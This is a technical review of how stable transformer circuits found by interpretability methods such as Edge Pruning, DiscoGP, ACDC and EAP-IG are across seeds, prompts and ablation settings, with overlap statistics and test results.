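Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. Their method, Edge Pruning, freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The component at the receiving end then reads

z × (current value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value).

An edge is intact when its mask z is 1 and fully ablated when z is 0. Training adjusts all the masks together to reduce the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, masks above a cutoff such as 0.5 become 1 and the others become 0.

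During training, each mask is a random gate rather than a fixed number. The algorithm draws u evenly from between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((1/β) · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α), z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, 1/β is a constant, and log α is the number that training adjusts for that edge. A high log α means that the gate is usually open. Stretching s slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clipping it makes many draws exactly 0 or exactly 1, so that training sees the edge fully removed or fully present.

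DiscoGP, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses similar gates but has three differences relevant to stability. Its gates are always fully open or fully closed when the model runs. Removed edges carry zero instead of a corrupted value, so the circuit has to work without background signal from the rest of the network. The loss is computed on the answer to the task rather than the whole output distribution. In both methods, the starting values of the adjustable numbers and the noise in every training step are random, but fixed by the random seed.

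A simplified version of min(1, a + b) shows how chance settles a tie. Suppose A's gate is open with probability p_A and B's with probability p_B, and each edge costs 0.1 when its gate is open. The output fails only when both gates are closed, so the expected loss is

(1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) + 0.1(p_A + p_B).

Suppose training starts at p_A = 0.92 and p_B = 0.90. B's edge is useful only when A's gate is closed, which happens 8% of the time. Its benefit of 0.08 is smaller than its penalty of 0.1, so training lowers p_B. This makes A's edge more useful, so p_A rises, which makes B's edge even less useful. Training ends with A's gate always open and B's always closed. If the starting values were swapped, B's edge would survive instead. With both probabilities at exactly 0.90, the benefit of each edge equals its penalty and the loss is 0.19, but even slight noise pushes training towards one of the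 two single-edge solutions, which have a loss of 0.10.

Learned masks therefore keep one duplicate and drop the other, as ACDC does, but the choice depends on the seed instead of the order of testing. They have an advantage over a single greedy pass, since a nearly closed gate can reopen if other gates close later. The sparsity penalty also counts all edges together, so it favours a route with two edges over an equivalent route with eleven. Gradient descent may still settle on the longer route if the early steps lead that way.

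Random gates can still produce consistent circuits when a network has only one way to do the task. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two Tracr models whose true circuits were known, and it recovered both circuits perfectly, but trained networks are less likely to have only one way to do a task.

### How far the circuits vary

Chen, Jin and colleagues tested all three approaches on GPT-2 small. For EAP, they changed only the names in the IOI prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, and kept the names the same length in tokens. EAP returned different circuits even though the logic of the task was the same, and the overlap between them fell steadily as k grew. Random selections would show the opposite trend, because they overlap more when they are larger. A likely reason is that a few edges have clearly high scores while the rest score close together, so a larger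 k adds edges whose ranks depend on the particular names. The EAP circuits also did the task rather poorly, and much worse than ACDC's at the same size. The result therefore applies to the edges that EAP ranks highly, which may not suffice for the behaviour.

Edge Pruning was run with two losses, and only the random seed varied between runs with the same loss. One loss was the original method's KL divergence, and the other was a task loss like DiscoGP's, which depends only on the answer.

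| Task | Loss | Lowest Jaccard index between two runs | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average edges per circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 319.8 | 98.65% |
| IOI | KL | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 498.5 | 96.95% |
| Python documentation | Task | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749.0 | 99.75% |
| Python documentation | KL | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,427.5 | 88.25% |

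Two circuits of equal size share 12% of their edges if their index is 0.064, and 51% if it is 0.340. These are the worst pairs, so typical pairs agree better. For IOI, random circuits would have an index of about 0.005 at the sizes found with the task loss and 0.008 at the sizes found with KL. Edge Pruning's selections are therefore far from random under either loss, and the larger size of the KL circuits explains almost none of their higher agreement.

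With learned masks and KL, 226 of the 787 IOI edges appeared in every run, a ratio of 0.29. ACDC had the same ratio, 174 of 608, when Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order of the heads. The ratio depends on the number of runs, so the match may be a coincidence, but it isn't evidence that learned masks are more consistent than ACDC.

For DiscoGP, they compared two seeds on each of nine tasks, most of them tests of grammar. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.185 on IOI to 0.264 on a mixture of the grammar tests, and every circuit had an accuracy of at least 97.3%. An index of 0.2 is well above chance, and they warn that researchers who try only a few seeds could mistake it for stability. On IOI they continued to twenty seeds. The average circuit had 987 edges. The first two circuits shared 292 edges, the first five shared 64, the first ten shared 32, and all twenty shared 20. All twenty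 had an accuracy of at least 99.7%. By the definitions in the first section, DiscoGP is stable in behaviour but not in its edges.

DiscoGP's 0.185 on IOI is higher than the 0.064 of Edge Pruning with a task loss, but the two figures are hard to compare because the first comes from one pair of runs, the second is the lowest of several, and the methods ablate differently. Edge Pruning's two losses are much easier to compare with each other, because the algorithm and the task stayed the same.

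### Why matching the whole output raises agreement

A task loss constrains a circuit only loosely. For IOI, any set of edges that makes the right name more likely than the wrong one is acceptable. KL divergence also depends on the probability of every other token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. Heads that are interchangeable for predicting the name may affect these other probabilities differently.

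Suppose that heads A and B each raise the logit of "Mary" by the same amount, and either is enough for the right answer, but B also raises the logit of "her". A loss that compares only the two names is the same whichever head is kept, so the choice depends on the seed. Under KL, dropping B changes the probability of "her" and raises the loss, so training favors keeping B on every run. KL also favors keeping heads that lower the logit of the right name, because removing them improves the task loss but moves the circuit's output away from the full model's. If two heads write exactly the same thing, KL can't distinguish them, and the choice between them still depends on chance.

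Chen, Jin and colleagues give a similar explanation and are suspicious of the higher agreement. They think KL probably makes the method keep edges that preserve the output as a whole rather than edges that perform the task, and that the apparent stability comes from these output-preserving edges. The size and accuracy of the circuits fit this explanation. The KL circuits for IOI have 56% more edges and are slightly less accurate. On the Python task, they have almost twice as many edges, and accuracy drops from 99.75% to 88.25%.

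Whether the extra edges are a defect depends on what the circuit should explain. Edges that set the probability of "her" are of little use for explaining how GPT-2 picks Mary over John, but they help explain how it completes such sentences, including why it predicts a name at all. When a researcher specifies the behaviour more precisely, fewer circuits reproduce it, so the seed or ordering has less effect on the result. Agreement between runs is therefore not a reason on its own to prefer KL, since a loss can increase agreement by requiring a different circuit.

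### Why EAP-IG does well in one comparison and badly in another

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the attribution methods EAP and EAP-IG with ACDC on sequence copying in the Pythia models. Both selected largely different edges from ACDC, with Jaccard indices between 0.28 and 0.60. Some of this difference would arise even with the same method, because two ACDC runs on fresh prompts of the same kind also disagree, with average indices from 0.39 to 0.79 depending on the model. The methods differed much more in performance. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, whereas ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

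Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.28 still share 44% of their edges, and with an index of 0.60 they share 75%. A circuit can have many of the right edges and fail because a signal has to pass through a whole chain of them. If a method includes each necessary edge independently with 90% probability, a chain of ten edges is complete only 35% of the time. ACDC measures the whole circuit after each removal, so it detects a break in the chain. EAP-IG ranks edges separately and may keep an edge leaving a head while dropping every edge entering it. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they prefer ACDC because of such disconnected selections.

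Hanna and colleagues had seen the extreme case with plain EAP on subject-verb agreement. They delete any component with no incoming or no outgoing edges in the circuit, and at 100 and 200 edges this removed the whole circuit. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task requires. EAP-IG scored that edge highly and avoided the failure.

Yet EAP-IG also leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a major comparison of circuit methods that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the version that blends the inputs has the best average performance, and other attribution methods remain competitive. The two findings are compatible because a method can have the best average and still fail on a particular task, and EAP-IG's results do vary from task to task. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's faithfulness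 levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from true patching quickly passed 0.8. On several of their other tasks, EAP-IG matched or beat true patching.

The circuit sizes in the Pythia comparison also favoured ACDC, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose them to suit ACDC and then held EAP-IG to the same number of edges. A method that needs more edges to complete its chains does badly under that limit, even if it would do well with more. On one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, naming the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with a KL loss became fully faithful only at 2,000 edges.

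Accuracy is also a stricter measure than the logit difference. Suppose the full model scores the right token 5 points above a chosen wrong one, and the circuit scores it 3 points above. The circuit recovers 60% of the logit difference, but if it scores some third token higher than both, its accuracy on that prompt is zero.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers assemble the circuit after scoring. Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, so every edge they choose has a path to the output. This procedure is also greedy, but it takes no new measurements, and the same scores always produce the same circuit, apart from exact ties. It gave more faithful circuits than simply taking the top k edges, the method Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. It doesn't guarantee that every component also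 receives a signal from the input, which is why the agreement circuits could still vanish.

A top ranking on MIB is little evidence that a method chooses consistently. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the benchmark as rewarding circuits that perform well with few components, and a method can produce such circuits with different edges on every run.

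## How can the stability of a circuit be measured?

Some measures of stability compare the edges in two circuits, and others compare what the circuits do. Both kinds of measure need a baseline. An overlap of 40% of edges may be high or low, depending on how many edges two unrelated circuits would share, and 90% accuracy means little if almost any circuit would reach it under the same test.

### Overlap by chance

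Suppose that two circuits each keep a random share p of a graph's edges. An edge is in both circuits with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so their Jaccard index will be about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia-1.4b keep 2.8% of the edges on average, so the index expected by chance is 0.028 / 1.972 = 0.014. Pairs of circuits from fresh prompts of the same kind had an average index of 0.385, far above chance. The table gives the same comparison for all five of their models. Its last column rescales the index J to (J − J₀) / (1 − J₀), where J₀ is the chance value, so 0 means chance and 1 means identical circuits.

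| Model | Edges kept | Chance index | Measured index | Measured ÷ chance | Rescaled index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.183 | 0.795 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.066 | 0.589 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.022 | 0.446 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.048 | 0.478 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.014 | 0.385 | 27 | 0.38 |

The last two columns rank the models in opposite orders. The ratio to chance is misleading here because its maximum depends on the size of the circuit. Two identical circuits would score 5.5 times chance in Pythia-70m and 70 times chance in Pythia-1.4b. The rescaled index has the same maximum in every model, and it shows the least agreement in Pythia-1.4b.

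When two circuits keep different shares p and q, the index expected by chance is pq / (p + q − pq). In a small graph, this chance value can be close to the measured one. As a check on their methods, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Circuits for the two rules had an average index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected by chance for circuits of their sizes.

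Random edges are also an easy baseline to beat. A working circuit needs unbroken paths from input to output, and some components probably serve many tasks, so circuits for two unrelated tasks may overlap more than random sets of edges would. An index above p / (2 − p) therefore shows that a method doesn't choose edges at random, but we would need to compare circuits for other tasks to show that it finds edges specific to the task.

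### Circuits of different sizes

The Jaccard index can't distinguish a small circuit inside a larger one from two circuits that partly overlap. Containment can, because it divides by the size of one circuit at a time:

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

If circuit A has 50 edges and all of them are among circuit B's 100, their Jaccard index is 0.5, the containment of A in B is 1, and the containment of B in A is 0.5. Two circuits of 75 edges that share 50 also have a Jaccard index of 0.5, but both of their containments are 0.67.

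Bayat Makou and colleagues report that circuits from rarer words tend to contain a larger share of the other circuits' edges than those circuits contain of theirs. Under the definition above, this follows from the circuits' sizes alone. Both containments have the same numerator, so the larger circuit always contains a greater share of the smaller one. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits from rarer words are larger, keeping 3.2% of the edges, while those from the most common words keep 2.5%.

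They also say that the larger circuits contain all of the smaller ones' edges, but the overlap is too low for that. In this model, circuits from words of different frequency have an average index of 0.366. At that index, a larger circuit would contain only about 61% of the smaller one's edges, given these two sizes.

The expected containment of a random circuit A in circuit B, meaning the fraction of A that lies in B, equals B's share of the graph, and the full graph contains every circuit completely. A containment score is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of both circuits.

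### Counting heads instead of edges

Many studies compare the attention heads in two circuits rather than the edges. This usually gives a higher overlap, because two circuits can use the same components and connect them differently. If one circuit has edges from A to C and from B to D, and another has edges from A to D and from B to C, they share all four components but no edges.

Node overlap may carry almost no information in a large graph. Pythia-1.4b has 408 heads and MLP blocks, each with 393 edges in the graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. A random 2.8% of the edges would include none of a given component's edges with probability 0.972³⁹³, or about 1 in 70,000. Two random circuits of this size would therefore almost certainly include every component, giving them a node overlap of 1 but an edge overlap of 0.014.

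Head overlap is more informative for small circuits, such as the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for IOI. But Merullo and colleagues (2024, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues) found that the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. An overlap of 78% between two runs on the same task would therefore be no evidence that the method had found something specific to that task.

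### Why the intersection shrinks

Another common measure is the number of edges that appear in every run. It depends heavily on the number of runs, because an edge that a method selects with probability r appears in all n runs with probability rⁿ. For r = 0.9 and n = 20, this is 0.12.

Suppose a network has a core of 100 edges and each run independently finds each edge with 90% probability. Two runs share 81 of these edges on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.82. The intersection of twenty runs contains only about 12 edges on average. The union also grows, because an edge that a method selects in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in twenty. Dividing the intersection of all runs by their union therefore makes any imperfect method look unstable given enough runs.

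How quickly the intersection shrinks is more informative than its final size. In the DiscoGP experiment from the previous section, the first two circuits shared about 30% of their edges. If every edge that DiscoGP might select had the same 30% chance of appearing in each circuit, five circuits would share about eight edges and ten would share none. Instead, five shared 64, ten shared 32 and all twenty shared 20. This slower decline suggests that a small group of edges is much more stable than the rest. For example, about 50 edges that each appear in 95% of runs would leave about 32 after ten runs and 20 after twenty. The stable group may therefore be more than twice as large as the final intersection, though this is a rough estimate from one sequence of seeds.

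Bayat Makou and colleagues call the edges found under all their input conditions the universal core. They used five conditions, with three draws for each: four with words of different frequency and a control that mixed them. In Pythia-1.4b, the universal core made up 27.2% of the circuit when they calculated it separately for each draw, and 15.4% under a stricter count across all the draws.

Recording how often each edge appears avoids most of this problem. A researcher can then form a majority core from the edges found in more than half of the runs. With twenty runs, this core will almost certainly include an edge that has a 90% chance of selection and exclude one that has a 10% chance. The measure can still fail when edges are redundant. If a network has five interchangeable edges and each run keeps one of them at random, each edge appears in about 20% of runs. The majority core then contains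 none of them, even though the behaviour needs one and every run found one.

### Testing circuits on other conditions

A transfer matrix directly tests whether two circuits do the same job, which overlap can't show. Each row is a circuit extracted from one condition, each column is a test condition, and each entry is the circuit's accuracy on that condition. The diagonal shows each circuit's accuracy on the condition it was extracted from.

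In a small example, Bayat Makou and colleagues test sequence copying in Pythia-160m with their standard prompts and with a variant that leaves out the ten unrelated words. The circuits from the two kinds of prompt have a Jaccard index of 0.539.

| | Tested without unrelated words | Tested on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit extracted without unrelated words | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit extracted from standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
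| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The fairest comparisons are within a column, because all the circuits are tested on the same prompts. Comparisons across a row mix the quality of the circuit with the difficulty of the prompts. The standard circuit scores 12 points higher on standard prompts than the circuit extracted from prompts without the unrelated words, and 6 points higher even on prompts without those words. The standard circuit therefore works well on both kinds of prompt, while the other circuit loses accuracy on the longer, standard prompts.

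Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise this matrix as 96.7% transfer. The figure matches the average of two ratios, 80.4 / 82.7 and 88.9 / 92.4, each of which divides a circuit's accuracy on the other condition by its accuracy on its own. Neither ratio compares the two circuits on the same prompts, so the average doesn't reflect the 12-point difference between them on standard prompts.

### Transfer efficiency

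A circuit may also transfer well only because most of its edges belong to a core that every condition shares. To measure the remaining edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues start with the universal core and add the edges specific to one condition. They then measure how much accuracy rises on that condition and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition.

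In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others. The transfer efficiency is 0.733 / 0.756 = 0.97, so the edges were nearly as useful on the other conditions. A value near 0 would mean that the edges helped only on their own condition, and a negative value would mean that they lowered accuracy on the others. In the transformers with two rules, where the circuits should differ, the average transfer efficiency was −0.056. So the measure can detect a real difference between mechanisms, at least in a small network where the difference is large.

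It is less clear which edges were added in the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues define them as the edges found under only one of the five conditions. But in all five models, the gain they report equals the entire accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. They probably added every circuit edge outside the universal core, including those found under two, three or four conditions. If so, high transfer efficiency is weaker evidence about the unique edges, because edges shared by several conditions should help on several conditions anyway.

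The ratio is also unreliable when the gain on the same condition is small or negative. With zero ablation in Pythia-70m, the added edges lowered accuracy by 0.115 on the same condition and by 0.127 on the others. The ratio of these changes is 1.10, which would look like perfect transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave the ratio undefined in such cases. A small gain can make a modest difference look large. With mean ablation in Pythia-1.4b, the gains were 0.141 on the same condition and 0.093 on the others, so the ratio was only 66% although the gains differed by less than five percentage points. The difference between the gains is therefore worth reporting along with the ratio.

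### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The accuracy of a circuit depends on which edges the evaluation leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation keeps the selected edges and ablates all others. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. For example, if a circuit includes only one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation still keeps all 200.

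Source-level evaluation can restore most of the model. If a researcher picked 2.8% of Pythia-1.4b's edges at random, about nine in ten components would have at least one selected outgoing edge. Those without one would mostly be in the last few layers, where components have few outgoing edges. Source-level evaluation would therefore keep about 98% of the edges in the graph, and a random circuit would be almost the same as the full model.

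Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the accuracy of their universal cores ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level, depending on the model. The increase from the edge level to the source level was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 0.22, and largest in Pythia-1.4b, at 0.85. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy rose from about 0.12 to about 0.97, above the 0.88 that the complete circuit achieved at the edge level.

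Such inflation also affects comparisons between two circuits. If the test restores nearly the whole model for both, they will behave alike whichever edges the method selected. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claims about which components matter, but it can't support claims about particular connections. Miller and colleagues likewise recommend testing a circuit specified by its edges with edge ablation, and a circuit specified at particular token positions with ablation at those positions.

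### How much the ablation method matters

Miller and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024 by testing published circuits in several different ways. They identified six choices behind any faithfulness score:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Whole attention heads, or separate query, key and value inputs |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or complete paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, the mean, random noise or a value from another prompt |
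| Token positions | All positions, or only some |
| Direction | Corrupting a clean run, or restoring a corrupted one |
| Which part to change | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices, so their faithfulness scores were not directly comparable, even when the studies used the same formula.

Their main example was the IOI circuit. Its original score was 87%, which rose when they ablated edges instead of heads. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ablating at every token position, rather than only outside the positions specified by the circuit, also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

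The circuit scored higher when the sentence introduced the repeated name before the other name. Its score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before calculating the percentage. Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. A prompt on which the full model barely prefers the right answer can therefore dominate the average of the percentages.

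The other circuits they tested were also sensitive. When they ablated edges, a circuit that completes Python documentation did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. In another task, Pythia-2.8b has to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with means gave about the one-third accuracy expected from random guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

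Different ablations test different claims, so these results don't show that the circuits are wrong. But a change of ablation can look like a change in the circuit. One response is to repeat each comparison under several ablations, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with resample, mean and zero ablation. This works only if the circuit still functions under each ablation. In their larger models, accuracy fell to near chance under zero ablation, which left little difference to measure.

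Li and Janson proposed another response in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Their method replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For a component A and a loss L, the constant is

a* = argminₐ E[L(model with A's output set to a)],

where E is the average over the prompts. The same constant replaces the output on every prompt, so it can't carry any information about the particular prompt. Zero and the mean are also constants, so the best constant never does more damage than either on the prompts used to choose it.

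This can matter when, for example, a component writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and later components use only the size of the signal, not its sign. Mean ablation would set the output to 0, a value the component never writes, and so disrupt the model even though the component carries no information that the task needs. Setting the output to 1 on every prompt would do no damage. In the sports task, too, the best constant couldn't consistently point to a wrong answer, since a constant that always favoured football, for instance, would be right for every footballer.

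Optimal ablation makes the replacement less arbitrary, but the best constant still depends on the researcher's choice of prompts and loss. Fitting many constants at once also gives the ablated model extra parameters that could make a circuit look better than it is, so researchers need to test the circuit on separate prompts. Optimal ablation also doesn't settle which of two duplicates to keep, since removing either one alone still does no damage.

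### Statistical tests of a circuit

A faithfulness score of 87% doesn't show whether a circuit is good enough to count as an explanation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed tests with explicit criteria for passing. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts. The tests allowed the circuit to win on between 40% and 60%.
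- *Independence.* After the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score on a prompt should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score on it.
- *Minimality.* Every edge should matter more than an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and repeated this at least 1,000 times. A circuit failed if any of its edges was not clearly above the 90th percentile of these effects.

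This description of minimality follows their aim, but the statistical test assumes that an edge is necessary and rejects this only if the evidence against it is strong. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that every edge is necessary.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known. The other four were for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and for induction and Python documentation in smaller transformers.

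| Circuit | Prompts on which the circuit beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a list | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, counting a proportion | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

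The last result is unclear because Shi and colleagues count the Python circuit as minimal in their main results but as a failure in their appendix, where fewer than half of its edges stand out from the irrelevant ones. The other two circuits were not minimal, since the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

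Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones built from paths between the input and the output. In the sufficiency test, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model, and the induction and Python circuits passed against random circuits with 30% as many. All four are therefore far more faithful than their size alone would explain, although none is equivalent to the full model.

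A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuit's edges came from outside the circuit being tested, but the Python circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For IOI and greater-than, Shi and colleagues also found that ablating the entire model with values from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This effect disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

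The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt therefore fails, but one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half passes. A small sample also makes the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass, because a circuit passes unless the data show a clear violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass for this reason.

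None of the five tests measures whether another run would find the same circuit, but the independence test can reveal one reason it might not. In a network with two identical sub-circuits, each would pass the equivalence and minimality tests but fail the independence test, because the other could still do the task. A circuit with this pattern of results may be one of several that work.

### Finding the prompts on which a circuit fails

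All these averages can hide rare failures. Suppose one circuit has a KL divergence of 0.06 from the full model on every prompt, and another has a divergence of 0.01 on 99% of prompts and 5 on the remaining 1%. Both average about 0.06, but the second circuit's output is very different from the model's on one prompt in a hundred.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for such prompts. They tested the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and Python documentation on the inputs where each circuit differed most from the full model. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the IOI circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs and on certain types of input. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest including the worst cases in the search for circuits as well, so that a method doesn't discard an edge needed for only a few prompts.

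A worst-case score depends on how many prompts the researcher tries. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 20 will contain no failures 82% of the time. A sample of 225, the size of the test sets for the Pythia circuits, will contain none 10% of the time. The largest error also tends to grow with sample size. Two circuits can therefore be compared only on the same prompts, or at a fixed percentile of the error distribution, such as the 99th.

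Comparing two circuits prompt by prompt can also reveal differences that don't show up in their average accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in models with at least 160 million parameters, pairs of their circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%, and circuits this accurate would agree often even if their errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The circuits may therefore make many of their errors on different prompts, even though they are about equally accurate overall.

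## How much does the circuit change with the examples and their wording?

Researchers want to know which edges matter across all the prompts that elicit a behaviour, but they can run only some of those prompts. A circuit is therefore an estimate from a sample, and a different sample may give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem for this reason, and measure how much circuits vary with the prompts, their wording and the settings of the method. Part of this variation is sampling noise, which more prompts would reduce. The rest may come from the model, if it processes differently worded prompts differently.

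### From single prompts to an average

Patching an edge e on one clean prompt x, with its corrupted partner x′, gives a score S(e, x, x′), the resulting change in the output metric. For that pair of prompts the score is exact. To choose edges for a whole task, researchers need the average over all its prompts,

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)],

and they estimate it with the average over n sampled prompts. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√n. Méloux and colleagues report the coefficient of variation, σ/|μ|, which allows comparisons between edges with large and small effects.

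One study calculated the exact score of every edge in GPT-2 small on each of a set of IOI prompts. An edge's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its score across prompts divided by the mean, was often close to 0.5. For EAP's gradient estimates it often exceeded 1, which means that the approximation adds noise to scores that already vary. The study attributes the instability of circuits to this variation. The average score of an edge depends on which prompts are in the sample, and the selection step can turn a small change in the averages into a different set of edges.

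Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If both have a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and their scores vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts puts them in the wrong order 23% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to 1%. If the coefficient is 1, as it can be for EAP, these figures rise to 36% and 13%. Scores on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would change these numbers, but any ranking of thousands of edges will contain many near ties.

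Méloux and colleagues also say that EAP's signal-to-noise ratio for a single prompt is often below 1. Averaging over 100 independent prompts makes the ratio ten times as high, so the averaged scores can reliably identify the few edges that score clearly higher than the rest, even when single-prompt scores are noisy.

### Resampled and paraphrased prompts

Their main experiments used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta with about a billion parameters. One version had extra training to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts in three ways:

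- *Bootstrap.* They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with replacement. Some prompts then occur several times, and about 37% are missing from any one dataset.
- *New datasets.* They generated fresh prompts for the same task.
- *Paraphrases.* They reworded the prompts, except for subject-verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple.

The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

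| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
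| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on agreement are trivial because its circuit for that task had only one edge. Without that row, the bootstrap average would be 0.50.

The table shows that fresh prompts usually change the circuit, but it is weak evidence for Méloux and colleagues' inference that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to shifts in the prompts, such as rewording. A bootstrap imitates drawing a new sample of the same size, so bootstrap circuits should agree about as well as circuits from new datasets of that size. The large gap in agreement suggests that something else differed between the experiments, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. So do the error rates on IOI, where Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with new datasets.

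They also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, because the Llama circuits for IOI agreed less under the bootstrap than GPT-2's did. The Llama circuits' lower accuracy may explain part of this difference, since GPT-2's had an error of only 11%. The ACDC circuits from Pythia models in the previous section are better evidence, because most of them were accurate and their overlap still tended to fall as the models grew.

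### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then held the data fixed and varied the method. In the instruction-trained Llama, they compared the circuits from seven configurations of EAP and its variants with the median circuit, the most central of the seven. For greater-than, the median circuit came from EAP-IG with summed scores and mean ablation. Using the median score across prompts and ablating with values from corrupted prompts instead gave a circuit that had an overlap of 0.086 with it. For IOI, the median circuit also came from EAP-IG, and a variant that takes gradients only at the clean and corrupted prompts gave a circuit that had an overlap of 0.071 with it.

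These circuits were very small. The greater-than circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so an index of 0.086 means they shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The IOI circuits had nine and six edges and shared one.

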